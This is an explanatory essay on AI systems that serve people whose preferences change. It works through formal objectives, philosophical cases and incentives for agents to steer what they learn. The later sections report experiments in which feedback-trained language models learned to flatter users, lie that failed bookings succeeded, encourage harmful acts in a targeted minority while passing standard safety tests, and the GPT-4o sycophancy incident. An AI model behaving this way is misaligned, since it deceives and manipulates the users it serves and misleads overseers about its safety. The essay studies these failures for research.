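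Every reward function scores every step, even steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. January Alice's and June Alice's reward functions therefore both score the salads she ate in January and the burger she wants in June. Their disagreement does no harm if the same policy is best under both, for example because both Alices like pasta best. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have.

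Designers still have to decide which preferences count if they treat theta as one more fact about the world and write a single reward function that depends on it. That function has to give tonight's burger a number, and the number could come from January Alice, June Alice or a mixture of the two. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such decision turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a fixed reward, if the agent keeps a record of everything that has happened and receives its whole score at the end.

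### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is a system that can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his original state or stays in it. The two possible Bobs score each step as follows.

| Who is scoring | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
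| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob would not want to see this material even if he were converted, and converted Bob would want to see it even if he had lost interest. Over ten steps, starting with original Bob, the totals are:

| Who is scoring | Never show it | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob scores all ten steps | 100 | −1,000 |
| Converted Bob scores all ten steps | −1,000 | 1,000 |
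| Each step scored by Bob as he is at that step | 100 | 800 |

Bob's original and converted selves want opposite policies, so the case is normatively ambiguous. In the last row, the system loses 100 at the first step, when Bob is still his original self, and gains 100 at each of the next nine. Converting him scores higher than doing nothing once there are at least three steps. With exactly three, the scores are 100 and 30.

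Many people will side with original Bob, since converted Bob exists only because of the system. But Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana gives a score of 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even for times when she would be tired. Someone who wanted the system to leave Bob alone may well want it to nudge Diana, though others will call that paternalistic.

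A formula that takes in only the states, actions, probabilities and rewards must give the same answer in both cases, so if the right answers differ, it will be wrong in at least one. One could object that the model simply omits what matters, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this kind of omission, but they doubt that designers could ever get everything relevant into the rewards. The objection is still a reason to look at how an agent changes a person, as well as at the scores before and after.

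### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing scores the agent should use. In the table, *R*(*t*, theta) is the score the person in cognitive state theta gives step *t*. Her actual state at step *t* is theta(*t*). The steps run from 0 to *H* − 1, so theta(*H*) is her state when the agent has finished. All the sums are expected values.

| Objective | What the agent aims for | Rationale | Main failure |
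|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Highest sum of *R*(*t*, theta(*t*)) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | The agent can gain by making her easier to please |
| Final | Highest sum of *R*(*t*, theta(*H*)) | People often judge best in hindsight | The agent can shape the person who will judge it |
| Initial | Highest sum of *R*(*t*, theta(0)) | The agent shouldn't gain from changes that its score ignores | Lock-in, and possibly lasting unhappiness |
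| Natural-shift | Highest sum of *R*(*t*, theta), averaged over the states she might have been in at step *t* if the agent had done nothing | People can change, but the agent doesn't choose how | It can still reward influence, and ignores improvements that need the agent's help |
| Constrained real-time | Highest sum of *R*(*t*, theta(*t*)) among policies that leave theta to develop as if the agent had done nothing | The agent may help but not influence | Often the agent can do little or nothing |
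| Myopic | Highest *R*(*t*, theta(*t*)) at the present step only | An agent that ignores the future won't plan to change people | It can change them anyway, and can't plan ahead to help them |
| Privileged | Highest sum of *R*(*t*, *p*), where *p* is one chosen cognitive state | Some states, such as being well informed, make for better judgement | Somebody has to choose *p* |
| Better by every self | A policy that every theta scores at least as high as doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for one theta without a loss for another | Nobody she could become has grounds to complain | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

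Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to the real-time objective, because they count each click as it happens. A defender of this objective could argue that, if the numbers are right, converting Bob is good for him, since 800 is more than 100. That conclusion requires adding up rewards over time and assuming that 100 for converted Bob equals 100 for original Bob, and philosophers dispute both steps. Bob could also exaggerate his scores. If original Bob knew how the system used them, he could report −10,000 instead of −100 to protect himself. Converted Bob could then raise his score until conversion had the higher total again, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

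The final objective gives the agent even more freedom. With a single step, converting Bob scores 100, because the converted Bob is the judge, while doing nothing scores 10. The usual way of training language models on human feedback has something in common with this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

Under the initial objective, the agent leaves original Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back in. Relearning his preferences every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would have kept them from changing. This is lock-in of one person's preferences. It differs from the delay in Tomašev and colleagues' model, where the assistant wasn't trying to hold anybody back.

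### The poet

An agent serving a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score each further step of it −10.

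An agent that serves Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It ignores the unhappy poet's scores, so it would do the same if each step were worth −1,000 to him or if he begged it to stop. It also changes Derek's preferences without aiming to, because living the life he first wanted makes him stop wanting it.

| Objective | What the agent does with original Bob | What it does with Derek |
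|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Converts him | Encourages poetry until the last step, then stops |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen Bob | Depends on the chosen Derek |
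| Better by every self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The natural-shift objective fails Derek because he would have stayed ambitious if the agent had done nothing, so it still scores the agent's actions by his ambitious preferences. The final objective leads to an odd schedule in which the agent pushes Derek to write until the last step and then stops. His old ambition returns, so he ends up approving of all the years he hated.

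The real-time objective gets Derek's case right but does badly with Bob, while the myopic objective does the reverse. A myopic recommender will also choose clickbait, because users lose trust in it only later. Privileging one cognitive state can work if designers choose well, but they again face the problem of deciding what people would want on reflection. Even a well-chosen state can fail if a person in that state prefers a life that leads away from it, as Derek did when he was ambitious.

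Only two of the eight objectives leave both men alone. Under the constrained real-time objective, the agent may not alter how a person's preferences develop, so Alice's assistant couldn't suggest a new dish if she might acquire a taste for it. ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, allows only influence that every possible self accepts. The original Bob rates any exposure as worse than inaction, so the agent does nothing. Carroll and colleagues regard this caution as ParetoUD's main weakness.

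One of the paper's minor examples shows another weakness of this objective. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The agent can raise his target only by making him anxious about dehydration. If he aims for three, he drinks two, which every possible version of Charlie scores higher than drinking one. The paper therefore lists making Charlie anxious as an optimal policy under this objective. Yet Charlie used to score his days at −1, and the anxious Charlie who drinks more scores his at −5. Each version compares the two amounts of water at his own fixed level of anxiety, so no version's score includes the harm of becoming more anxious. That harm comes from the change in Charlie's cognitive state, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly score such changes.

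Carroll and colleagues find that under each of the eight objectives, the agent either has reason to influence people in ways they may not want or is so cautious that it often does nothing. They show this with small, hand-made examples. One bad case is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere, but it doesn't show how often the objective would fail in practice, and a ninth objective might do better. They are cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

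### Choosing for one's own later selves

Philosophers have studied the same problem for people who choose for themselves. Parfit discussed past desires in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a man wanted for most of his life to be a poet and no longer does. He doesn't seem to have a strong reason to write poems now. But if the desires he will have in twenty years should count, it isn't obvious why those he had twenty years ago shouldn't count at all.

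One answer is that people want many things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes. If Alice wants stew for tonight but has lost interest by evening, ordering something else doesn't let her down. Parfit pointed out that some desires don't carry this condition. A young man may want to be a poet whatever he comes to want later. Alice's January instruction was of this second kind, since she told the assistant to refuse her later requests, so the assistant can't treat it as having lapsed when she changed her mind.

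Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a case in which the past seems to matter more. Blandine spent years wanting to play in a band, but she has now given up that wish completely and is committed to particle physics. On the day a university offers her a place, friends ask her to join their new band. Most people would tell her to study physics, but some would hesitate if she had made great sacrifices for her music. Pettigrew discusses whether a person can owe something to a past self whose sacrifices have benefited them.

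Future preferences raise a further difficulty if they depend on the choice. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns experiences, such as becoming a parent, that can change what a person values. Paul argues that such an experience may also teach her something she couldn't have learned any other way. If it does, she can't know beforehand how much she would value it. An agent could use the experience of thousands of parents to predict how satisfied someone like her would be, but Paul doubts that choosing on that basis would be authentic. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle whether she should go by the values she has now or those she would have as a parent.

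Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child, and the book came partly out of that decision. It treats a person as a group of selves, past, present and future, whose values may conflict. The person should score each outcome by a weighted sum:

group utility = *w*₁ × past utility + *w*₂ × present utility + *w*₃ × future utility

The weights add up to 1, and there can be as many selves as the case requires. She then chooses the option with the highest expected group utility, using her present beliefs about what will happen.

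Suppose Alice's assistant applies this in June to a choice between a salad and a burger.

| Dinner | January Alice | June Alice | December Alice | Weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Burger | 0 | 8 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

With the first set of weights, the assistant orders the burger. Moving a tenth of the total weight from June to January switches the order to salad. The method makes the disagreement precise, but the weights need a separate argument, and the second part of Pettigrew's book is about how to set them. One possibility, which Parfit defended, is to care less about selves to whom one is less psychologically connected. If Alice has changed a great deal since January, that would reduce January's weight.

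An obvious objection is that lotteries give the different selves no common scale. Pettigrew considers several remedies, including a Zero-One Rule that gives each self's worst option 0 and her best option 1. If salad and burger are the only options, January and December Alice now score the salad 1 and the burger 0, while June Alice does the opposite. With the first set of weights, the dinners tie at 0.5. Per unit of weight, December Alice, who hardly cared which she got, now has as much influence as January Alice, who cared a great deal. Any other common scale would also require an assumption about how strongly the different selves feel.

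The problem is more serious when a choice changes the preferences by which the person will later judge it. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and training for the police. Conservation suits her present values better. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose she scores conservation 8 both now and later, while police work scores 4 now and 9 once she has adapted. If her present self has weight *w* and her later self has weight 1 − *w*, conservation totals 8 and police work totals 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 5*w*, which is higher only if *w* is below 0.2.

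That may be reasonable for a person weighing up her own career, but an agent that uses the same sum can exploit it. Suppose the sum covers Bob's ten steps and counts only the Bobs who would exist. If the system does nothing, only original Bob exists and the total is 100. If it converts him, original Bob scores the ten steps −1,000 and converted Bob scores them 1,000, so the total is 1,000 − 2,000*w*, where *w* is original Bob's weight. Converting him therefore scores higher than doing nothing whenever *w* is below 0.45. If each Bob is weighted by how long he lasts, *w* is only 0.1 and conversion scores 800, the same as under the real-time objective. To prevent this, designers would have to give less weight to selves that the agent had improperly created, so they would need to say which changes are improper.

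### When a change is legitimate

Economists and lawyers have faced a similar question about nudges, which influence people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person who received it would judge herself better off afterwards, given full information and time to reflect. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why this test fails when the nudge changes her values. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. But the government led him to do something he didn't want to do, and relied on the adoption to change his values.

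Even when people choose for themselves, expecting to be glad afterwards can be a bad reason for a choice. Pettigrew adapts an example from Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants to have a baby, but she has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months avoids this risk. Yet if she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she conceived when she did. Hardly anyone thinks her future gladness is a good reason not to wait.

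Requiring approval both before and after would protect the man who didn't want to adopt, but Pettigrew argues that this version fails as well. It can also leave an assistant with nothing to recommend. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has planned a novel that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

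Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* focuses on how a change comes about. Ammann argues that AI systems must avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones. An assistant that manipulated Alice into loving lentils would cause an illegitimate change. One that kept her from ever encountering a reason to give up meat might prevent a legitimate one, even if it satisfied her every evening.

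As a starting point, Ammann proposes a test of self-determination. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the more able she is to slow, stop or redirect it. Suppose Alice suspects she has been missing something about lentils, asks for a month of lentil dishes and knows she can quit at any time. If she ends up loving them, the change is plainly hers, which it would not be if the assistant had produced the same love of lentils by secretly sending her a month of slanted articles.

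Many real changes in preference are only partly self-determined. The assistant might list lentils first on every menu because they are the easiest dish to supply. Position alone can affect what people choose, and Pettigrew cites experiments by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji in which people were more likely to choose the first of two products they saw. Alice could scroll down whenever she liked, but she may not realise that the order is influencing her. An agent that used self-determination to decide which preferences count would therefore need to know how much is enough.

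The test has a more serious problem with people who deliberately bind their later selves. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. In Pettigrew's modern version, Fernando can sign up to a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his pension payments to charity after he retires. He can't reverse the decision, and he expects that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

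Both men freely decide to bind themselves, and nobody manipulates them. But the arrangement is meant to stop the older man from changing course. An agent that enforces it holds him to preferences he has freely given up, while one that releases him overrides a decision he made for exactly this situation. Ammann's test supports both sides, because it requires respect for a person's control over her own development, and his younger and older selves both claim that control.

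The assistant could reduce the conflict over Alice's diet by waiting a week before acting on a request to drop her January rule. One hungry evening then couldn't undo the rule, but a lasting change of mind would. This handles temptation fairly well, but it gives the later self the final say, so it wouldn't satisfy the young nobleman, who feared a lasting change of mind.

### Governing how preferences form

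If no single self is the right judge, designers could instead limit how an agent may change people. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose this in *Constructive Alignment*, a machine ethics workshop paper. They argue that people construct their preferences partly through the tools they use, so an AI system they use every day can't avoid influencing those preferences. They also think it is too conservative to require that a policy be better by every self's judgment, since doing nothing always meets that requirement. In their model, the agent still pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet certain constraints.

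They describe five conditions. The agent should not create lasting conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which run from passing wants through practical goals and identity to basic values. The person, judging by her final preferences, should not reject the course of events that led to them. The agent should limit how much it changes her preferences. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what she wants. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

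Together these constraints can separate Bob from Diana, which no formula based only on the earlier rewards could do. Both would approve of their changes in hindsight, but the conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana about anything. The constraints also protect Derek, because as an unhappy poet he would reject the life the agent had pushed him into. The improvement comes from considering the agent's effect on a person's beliefs separately from its effect on her scores. This separation would not help if the system drew Bob into a political movement he had never cared about by telling him only true things. Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint on beliefs to factual errors and deliberately leave out moral disagreement.

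The limit on influence is the easiest to put into numbers. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy with her expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They measure the distance between the two at each step and require that

the sum of the distances ≤ *B*, and each distance ≤ delta

where *B* is a total budget for influence. Suppose Alice's liking for lentils would stay at 3 out of 10 without the assistant, but with it rises over five weeks from 3 to 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The distances are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. A budget of 4 would rule this policy out.

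The formula has two flaws. First, Kanwal and Tran introduce delta as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits how far Alice's liking is from the baseline at any one time. With a delta of 1, the assistant would break the rule in the fourth week, even though her liking never moved by more than half a point a week. A sudden jump of a whole point would be allowed. Second, the formula compares averages. A policy with an even chance of moving her liking to 0 or to 6 has an average of 3, so its measured influence is zero, although it is certain to change her a great deal. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence avoids this second flaw by comparing all the ways her preferences might develop and how likely each one is.

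Better formulas could fix both. Choosing the baseline is harder, because it requires a judgement about what would have been acceptable without the agent. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly where addiction, discrimination or violence has already shaped what a person wants, because protecting her preferences from influence would preserve the harm. They haven't tested the proposal on people, and they leave others to choose the budgets, the distance measure and the division into layers.

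The constraints also would not settle what the assistant should order for Alice in June. She switched from salad to burgers without its help, so limiting its influence does little to decide between them. Whether the order meets the requirement that she approve in hindsight depends on when she looks back. In June she would approve of the burger, but by December she may prefer salad again.

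## Why the agent may gain by changing what people like

The dinners the assistant orders can change Alice's tastes. Suppose the assistant's score each evening is Alice's rating of her dinner, out of 10. At first, she rates stew 7 and lentils 4. Each lentil dinner raises her rating of the next one by half a point, up to 9, while her rating of stew stays the same.

If the assistant orders stew for thirty evenings, it scores 210. If it orders lentils instead, the first ten dinners score 62.5 in total, 7.5 less than stew would have. But the other twenty score 9 each, which brings the month's total to 242.5. An assistant that aims for the highest total therefore orders lentils, even though Alice now prefers stew.

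The assistant could learn to change her taste without wanting to manipulate her, or even having a concept of manipulation. Her taste affects its score, as the restaurant's opening hours do, and the assistant can change her taste. A system that learns by trial and error doesn't need to work this out, because training strengthens whichever ordering habits earn higher scores, including any that make people easier to please.

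Alice might be glad to have acquired this taste, but the assistant would have the same kind of reason to lower her standards by giving her several bad dinners in a row.

Carroll and colleagues, who compared the eight objectives, say an agent influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it influences her. The lentil plan fits this definition. The backward pull in Google DeepMind's model was influence without such an incentive, because nothing in that model rewarded the assistant for it.

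### Agents that steer what they are taught

An agent that is still learning what to value can also gain by influencing the evidence it learns from, even if nobody's tastes change. For example, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) notes that the agent could question people when they are tired, choose whom to ask, phrase a question to invite a particular answer, or bribe somebody.

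In Armstrong's deliberately absurd example, an agent is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Its utility is the number of cakes if it ought to bake, and the number of deaths if it ought to kill. It can ask its programmers first, and their answer will settle which it ought to do.

| The agent's situation | Expected utility if it asks | Expected utility if it doesn't ask |
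|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know the answer, and judges its later actions by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It doesn't know the answer, and judges its later actions by the values it will then have | 2 | 1.5 |
| It has worked out that the answer will be "cake", and judges its later actions by the values it will then have | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 3 with probability 0.5. The agent in the top row refuses to ask because of a design error. It knows it would bake a cake after hearing "cake", but it values that cake at only 0.5 because it is currently only 50% sure that cake is right. Armstrong notes that this mistake is easy to make without realising it. The agent in the middle row doesn't have this error, so it values asking at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2.

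The bottom row shows a subtler problem. The agent can predict that if it asks, it will hear "cake", and that making one cake will then give it a utility of 1. Until it is told, its values stay evenly split between cake and death, so causing three deaths is worth 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows what the answer would be. If its options were three cakes or one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

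To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a rule called conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function *u* and every action the agent could take:

expected later probability that *u* is correct = present probability that *u* is correct

An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must already believe that cake is the right answer. Likewise, someone who knows what tomorrow's evidence will show should believe it today. The agent can still learn, but it can't expect any action to move its values in a particular direction.

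Armstrong then shows that the rule must also hold given any further fact. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. It expects somebody to tell it that the harder one is the right one. Its probability that cake is right would stay at 0.5, so it would satisfy the simple rule. But its expected utility would fall from 1.5 to 1, so it would still avoid the conversation. Armstrong gives the stronger rule but no method for building an agent that obeys it, and suspects the rule may be too strict to be useful.

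The paper's other proposal compensates the agent for changes in its values. When people replace its utility function *u* with *v*, its score from then on is:

*v* − (expected *v* after the change) + (expected *u* without the change)

Suppose the assistant expects 7 points from serving Alice if she loves stew and 4 if she loves lentils. Normally it would lose 3 points when Alice told it she had switched. With compensation it expects 4 − 4 + 7 = 7 points, so it has no reason to prevent the change or bring it about. But it also has no reason to protect the means people use to update it. And until the change comes, it would sacrifice anything it will value later for the slightest gain now. For example, it would cancel the contract with the only lentil supplier to get the stew delivered a minute sooner.

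### Learning that the agent cannot steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out which learning processes allow this kind of steering when an agent pursues its reward function while still learning it. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, and the first parent the child asks settles which. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1.

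| What the child knows in advance | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|
| Its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor" | Riggable: its own choice determines which reward function it should expect |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | Unriggable but influenceable: no choice favours either career on average, but the result can still depend on whom it asks |
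| Its parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable: the answer is a fact about the world, and it can only discover it |

The child in the top row asks its mother. It would do so even if it lost 1 point by asking her, because it would still score 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor. Yet a banker and a doctor would both consider the lost point a waste. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent accept a guaranteed loss like this one, as measured by every reward function it might learn.

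An agent can gain by changing its rewards even when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

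In a small simulation, Armstrong and colleagues placed an agent between money and a stethoscope, with two parents who would both answer "doctor" if asked. The agent had this information but took the money without asking, because its learning process gave the banker reward half the weight until it asked. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation and −0.1 by the correct reward function. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

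Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what people would have said in other circumstances. If they tell an agent to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. If they tell it to maximise what somebody would have written had the agent never been turned on, it gains nothing by forging a note, because the forgery contains no information about what that person would have written. Alice's assistant could similarly aim for what she would have liked if it had never ordered her a dinner.

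This approach has two drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to decide a great deal in advance. The assistant would also have to estimate what Alice would have liked in circumstances that never occurred.

### How far ahead the agent plans

The lentil plan scores higher than stew only if the assistant plans far enough ahead. Over *H* evenings, for any *H* of at least ten, lentils score 9*H* − 27.5 and stew scores 7*H*. Lentils score higher when 2*H* is more than 27.5, which means from fourteen evenings onwards, so an assistant that plans a week at a time orders stew.

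Carroll and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for an agent that adds up a person's ratings as she gives them. It covers cases with two possible reward functions, in which every action has a certain effect and the person can't change back once the agent has influenced her. Write *r*(changed) for the average reward per step that some policy would earn in the long run after the change, and *r*(unchanged) for the best long-run average without it. If

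*r*(changed) − *r*(unchanged) > epsilon

for some epsilon greater than zero, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. The agent pays for the change once but gains from it at every later step, so over enough steps the cost per step shrinks towards nothing. The proof doesn't determine how long is long enough, and whether a real person offers such a lasting gain is a separate question that only evidence about people can answer.

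A longer horizon also gives an agent more ways to influence people, since it can't learn a plan that takes ten dinners if its training stops after five. These points seem to favour short horizons, which some researchers have recommended.

With clickbait, a short horizon does worse than a long one. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site scores its ordinary articles 5 and its clickbait 8. After one piece of clickbait, she permanently stops trusting the site and scores ordinary articles 3 and clickbait 1. A recommender that considers only the present step shows clickbait first, because 8 is more than 5. It then shows ordinary articles, which now score 3 each, and ends up with 35 over ten steps. Showing her only ordinary articles would have scored 50.

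A recommender that looks two steps ahead avoids this. It compares clickbait followed by an article, worth 11, with an article followed by clickbait, worth 13. So it shows an article now and plans clickbait for the next step. When that step comes, it makes the same comparison, so the clickbait never appears. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They add that a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn that making users addicted increases its reward.

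The incentive can also appear only at intermediate horizons. In one example, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step.

| Horizon in steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −11 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

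Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer would therefore create an incentive to influence people by shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution, or by lengthening it from 4 steps to 10.

### Evidence from simulations and from ChatGPT

In the experiment mentioned earlier, conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, so an AI can change minds. But the experiment doesn't show whether a system trained to please people would be rewarded for changing them and learn to do it. To find out, researchers have to train a system on people's reactions and watch what it learns.

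Early evidence of this kind came from simulated recommender systems. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users with a published model of how preferences shift and tested several recommenders on the same group. One that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove the users' preferences towards a single spot. A short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. When the users saw random content, their preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

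The long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one on the researchers' measure of unwanted influence. The short-sighted one did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences. The simulated users changed according to rules the researchers chose, so the study shows what training would reward if real people changed in the same way. The researchers wrote at the time that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

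Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this question in language models. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

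| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
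| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users, only some of whom responded well to harmful encouragement. Even when those users made up just 2% of the mixture, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everybody else sensible advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

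In the therapy and political settings, the model mainly learned to please users as they already were. Years of such agreement might well change a person, but the training rewarded only the agreement. The advice setting is closer to the lentil plan, because there the model improved its later ratings by affecting what users did. But Williams and colleagues call the feedback in that setting unrealistic, since they arranged for the harmful choice to turn out pleasantly.

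No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that the result still matters if a small minority of real people would give such feedback. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which used real evaluators and found that training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

About half a year later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

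The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that its changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Some testers had sensed before the launch that the model was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because users had rated the new version favourably in trials, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. Users' approval therefore favoured the sycophantic model both in training and in the decision to release it.

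This is better evidence than any simulation provides that rewarding approval can produce sycophancy in practice. But it comes from a company's account of its own mistake, not from an experiment that varied only the reward signal. We also learn little from it about whether users' preferences changed over those few days. None of these studies follows real people whose preferences changed because a system had learned that changing them would increase its reward.

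### Removing the incentive

A short planning horizon would prevent the lentil plan but not flattery. The harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues found appeared in conversations of only one or two exchanges, and the short-sighted recommender in the 2022 simulation still shifted its users' preferences. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, the harmful behaviour did not increase much. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better training methods to make long-term manipulation more effective.

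Williams and colleagues also tested two remedies that developers might try first. They mixed ordinary safety training into each round, making up as much as 75% of the data. The model behaved almost as badly in the therapy setting but did better on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

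The 2022 recommender study penalises influence directly. Its authors first train a network on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then choose a course of development that they consider safe, such as the one people would follow without the recommender. The penalty is the sum over all steps of

(value of what the person chose, by her actual preferences) − (value of the same choice, by her safe preferences)

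Once Alice rates lentils 9, each lentil dinner has a penalty of 5, because she would have rated it only 4 by her old preferences. If the penalty counts in full, a lentil dinner is worth 4 to the assistant and stew is worth 7, so the assistant no longer gains from the lentil plan. In the simulations, the network predicted preference shifts almost as well as a method that was given the true rules.

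But subtracting the full penalty leaves only the value of each dinner as judged by Alice's safe preferences. This is the natural-shift objective, which pushed Derek into a life of poetry he hated.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) want the agent to ignore any reward that comes through changes in the person's mind. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are one example. The agent calculates the reward for an action as though the delicate part would follow its natural course whatever the agent did.

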